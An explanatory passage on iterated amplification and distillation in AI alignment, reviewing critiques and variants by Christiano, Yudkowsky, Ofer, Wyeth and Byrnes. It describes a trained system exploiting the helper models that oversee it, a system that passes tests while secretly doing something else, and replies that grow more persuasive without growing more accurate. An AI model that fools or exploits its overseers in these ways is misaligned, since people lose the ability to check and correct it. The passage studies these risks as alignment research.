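Charlie Steiner objected, in a comment on Christiano's essay, that amplification lacks Go's safeguard of someone eventually winning the game, which keeps the network's predictions tied to reality. Steiner withdrew part of the comment after realising that Christiano's "tree" was a tree of subquestions, and said this made the analogy with Go much tighter.

Another commenter answered that chains of questions also end, because at some point a person answers without consulting a model. The reply was that this is true of the training data, but that a simulated game of Go has a winner even if both players move at random, whereas a model that consults copies of itself gets no such signal. A further comment conceded that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" and more likely to be stable, and gave this as part of the motivation for the experiments.

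The reply is right that unaided answers tie the loop to something outside the model, but they do so only for the simplest questions, whereas the result of a Go game tests a whole line of play. Suppose that H judges each part of a transit budget correctly but always leaves out maintenance when adding up the total. Every unaided answer is right, but the loop converges on totals that are too low. Further rounds cannot reveal the mistake, just as further training cannot reveal an error in a coded reward.

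H's judgement can also change during training, because H responds to X's replies and X keeps changing. Christiano and colleagues therefore had to keep retraining H′. If X's replies became more persuasive without becoming more accurate, H's answers could get worse, and X would then learn from those worse answers.

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) makes a related argument that training schemes in which helper models train or check a main system fail if the main system exploits the helpers. It rates the main system's ability to do so as high in iterated amplification that copies answers and medium in training on a learned reward model. It rates the incentive to exploit a helper as low for ordinary imitation and high for a learned reward. Christiano and colleagues used imitation in their experiments, but they suspect that many important applications would learn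 a reward function from the amplified system's judgements and train X to maximise it, which would bring back the incentive to exploit.

### Small errors of imitation

Yudkowsky grants that an exact imitation of a trustworthy person would be just as trustworthy. He doubts that an inexact one would be, especially when later models imitate teams made up of earlier imitations. He would be fairly comfortable with a model that behaves exactly like Christiano with an IQ five points lower, but a model that people cannot tell apart from a person could still differ in any way they fail to notice. He compares this to testing a program that solves Rubik's cubes. The tests would confirm that it solves them, but they could miss other things it does, such as secretly transmitting radio signals.

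He also denies that a system made of aligned parts must be aligned. If many well-meaning people each carry out one step of a long calculation, it's possible that none of them understands what the calculation is for, in which case their good intentions have no influence on it. Amplification runs this risk when it breaks a problem into parts so small that no copy or person sees the whole problem.

Christiano agrees that his approach cannot rely on perfect imitation. The amplified system is more capable than the model it trains, and he wants it to understand that model's reasoning well enough to recognise harmful side effects. Other methods would search for situations where the model is most likely to behave badly. If both worked, the remaining errors would make the model less competent without giving it a harmful aim. He says both problems are hard, and that if either proved impossible to solve,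 he would be largely convinced his approach was doomed. He also accepts that amplification works only if it adds capability without harmful optimisation. He thinks the disagreement is about how far people can break up intellectual work, and experiments on simple tasks might settle it.

This reply addresses the invisible errors in the table, and it works if a more capable overseer makes nearly all of them visible. The 2018 experiments cannot show whether that would happen, because the program that replaced H had no insight into X and checked only its answers.

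### The cost of safe distillation

Ofer, another commenter on Christiano's essay, argued that a safe distillation step would probably be uncompetitive. Developers who train only in ways they can trust search a smaller set of possible systems, so developers without that limit would probably find a more capable one at about the same time.

Ofer estimated how much longer a developer with a fixed budget would need to build a system with general human-level abilities if the system had to be aligned and built using iterated amplification. Ofer gave a 5% chance that it would take at most twice as long, 30% for at most ten times as long and 60% for at most a hundred times as long. These are one person's guesses, and they assume that distillation consists only of supervised learning plus whatever is needed to make it safe.

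Christiano was more optimistic. The discussion cites his earlier estimate of a very good chance, perhaps as high as 50%, that the basic strategy could eventually produce safe systems as capable as the best of their kind. But he also regards even a tenfold slowdown as almost certainly fatal to the approach. His experiments only doubled the computation, but they included none of the extra inspection he thinks safe distillation would need.

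### A slightly smarter adviser

In 2025 Cole Wyeth, working with Abram Demski, proposed a variant called adversarially robust augmentation and distillation. Wyeth considers earlier forms of iterated amplification highly unstable and wants to make the amplification step safer. In his variant, a person consults a separately trained AI adviser that is only slightly more capable than the person. A protocol limits which advice the person may use, so that no advice can do harm in expectation. Training then produces a successor that imitates the person and adviser working together and takes the person's place in the next round.

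Wyeth gives an example of how such a protocol could treat advice. A person can take $6 or accept a gamble that draws one of ten numbers at random and pays $10 if a certain calculation on that number gives a 1. The calculation is too hard for the person. If the adviser proves that seven of the numbers pay, the gamble is worth at least $7, so the person should accept it. If the adviser proves this for only five, the person should refuse, because the adviser may have kept quiet about the numbers that lose. But if the person knows that the other five calculations are too hard for the adviser as well, the person can infer nothing from the adviser's silence about them. Each then has an even chance of paying, and the gamble is worth $7.50.

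No one has invented the protocol yet. Wyeth put the risk of catastrophic failure at around 25% even if everyone did everything right, and later doubted that the proposal was workable as it stood. One reason for the doubt is that a language model can store the results of a huge amount of computation during its initial training. This makes it hard to tell what is too difficult for the model, which the last case in the example depends on knowing.

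Steven Byrnes raised an objection to distillation that also bears on Christiano's version. Imitation may capture what a person knows at one moment but not how that person learns over weeks and months, so each distillation could lose a large part of the person's ability. Byrnes suggested a test in which AlphaZero trains by self-play to a chess rating of 2,500, with copies saved along the way. A second network is trained on those copies, and its weights are then frozen. The test is whether it can continue improving to 3,500. Byrnes is confident that it would fail because AlphaZero improves through self-play and weight updates, which the second network would no longer have. Wyeth agrees that current methods would fail, but expects that future imitation learners could succeed if they had access to the game and played about as many games as AlphaZero.

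Adding another way of learning would solve the problem of ability, but Byrnes pointed out that it would undermine the argument for safety. If a Pac-Man program first imitates people who are kind to the ghosts and then trains on the score, it will soon stop being kind. Iterated amplification is meant to avoid this by keeping H's judgement as the only source of new training targets.

Recent work offers indirect evidence on whether AI systems can help correct errors between rounds. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that AI agents working as automated researchers had found training methods that reduced alignment failures such as deception and sycophancy in other models while preserving their capabilities. The agents' best method still worked on a model 4.5 times as large and outperformed ideas from experienced researchers. The experiment did not test iterated amplification, and it scored the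 methods with safety benchmarks and a behavioural audit. Its results therefore apply to errors that people already know how to measure, and correcting those is the easier part of Mennen's condition to meet.
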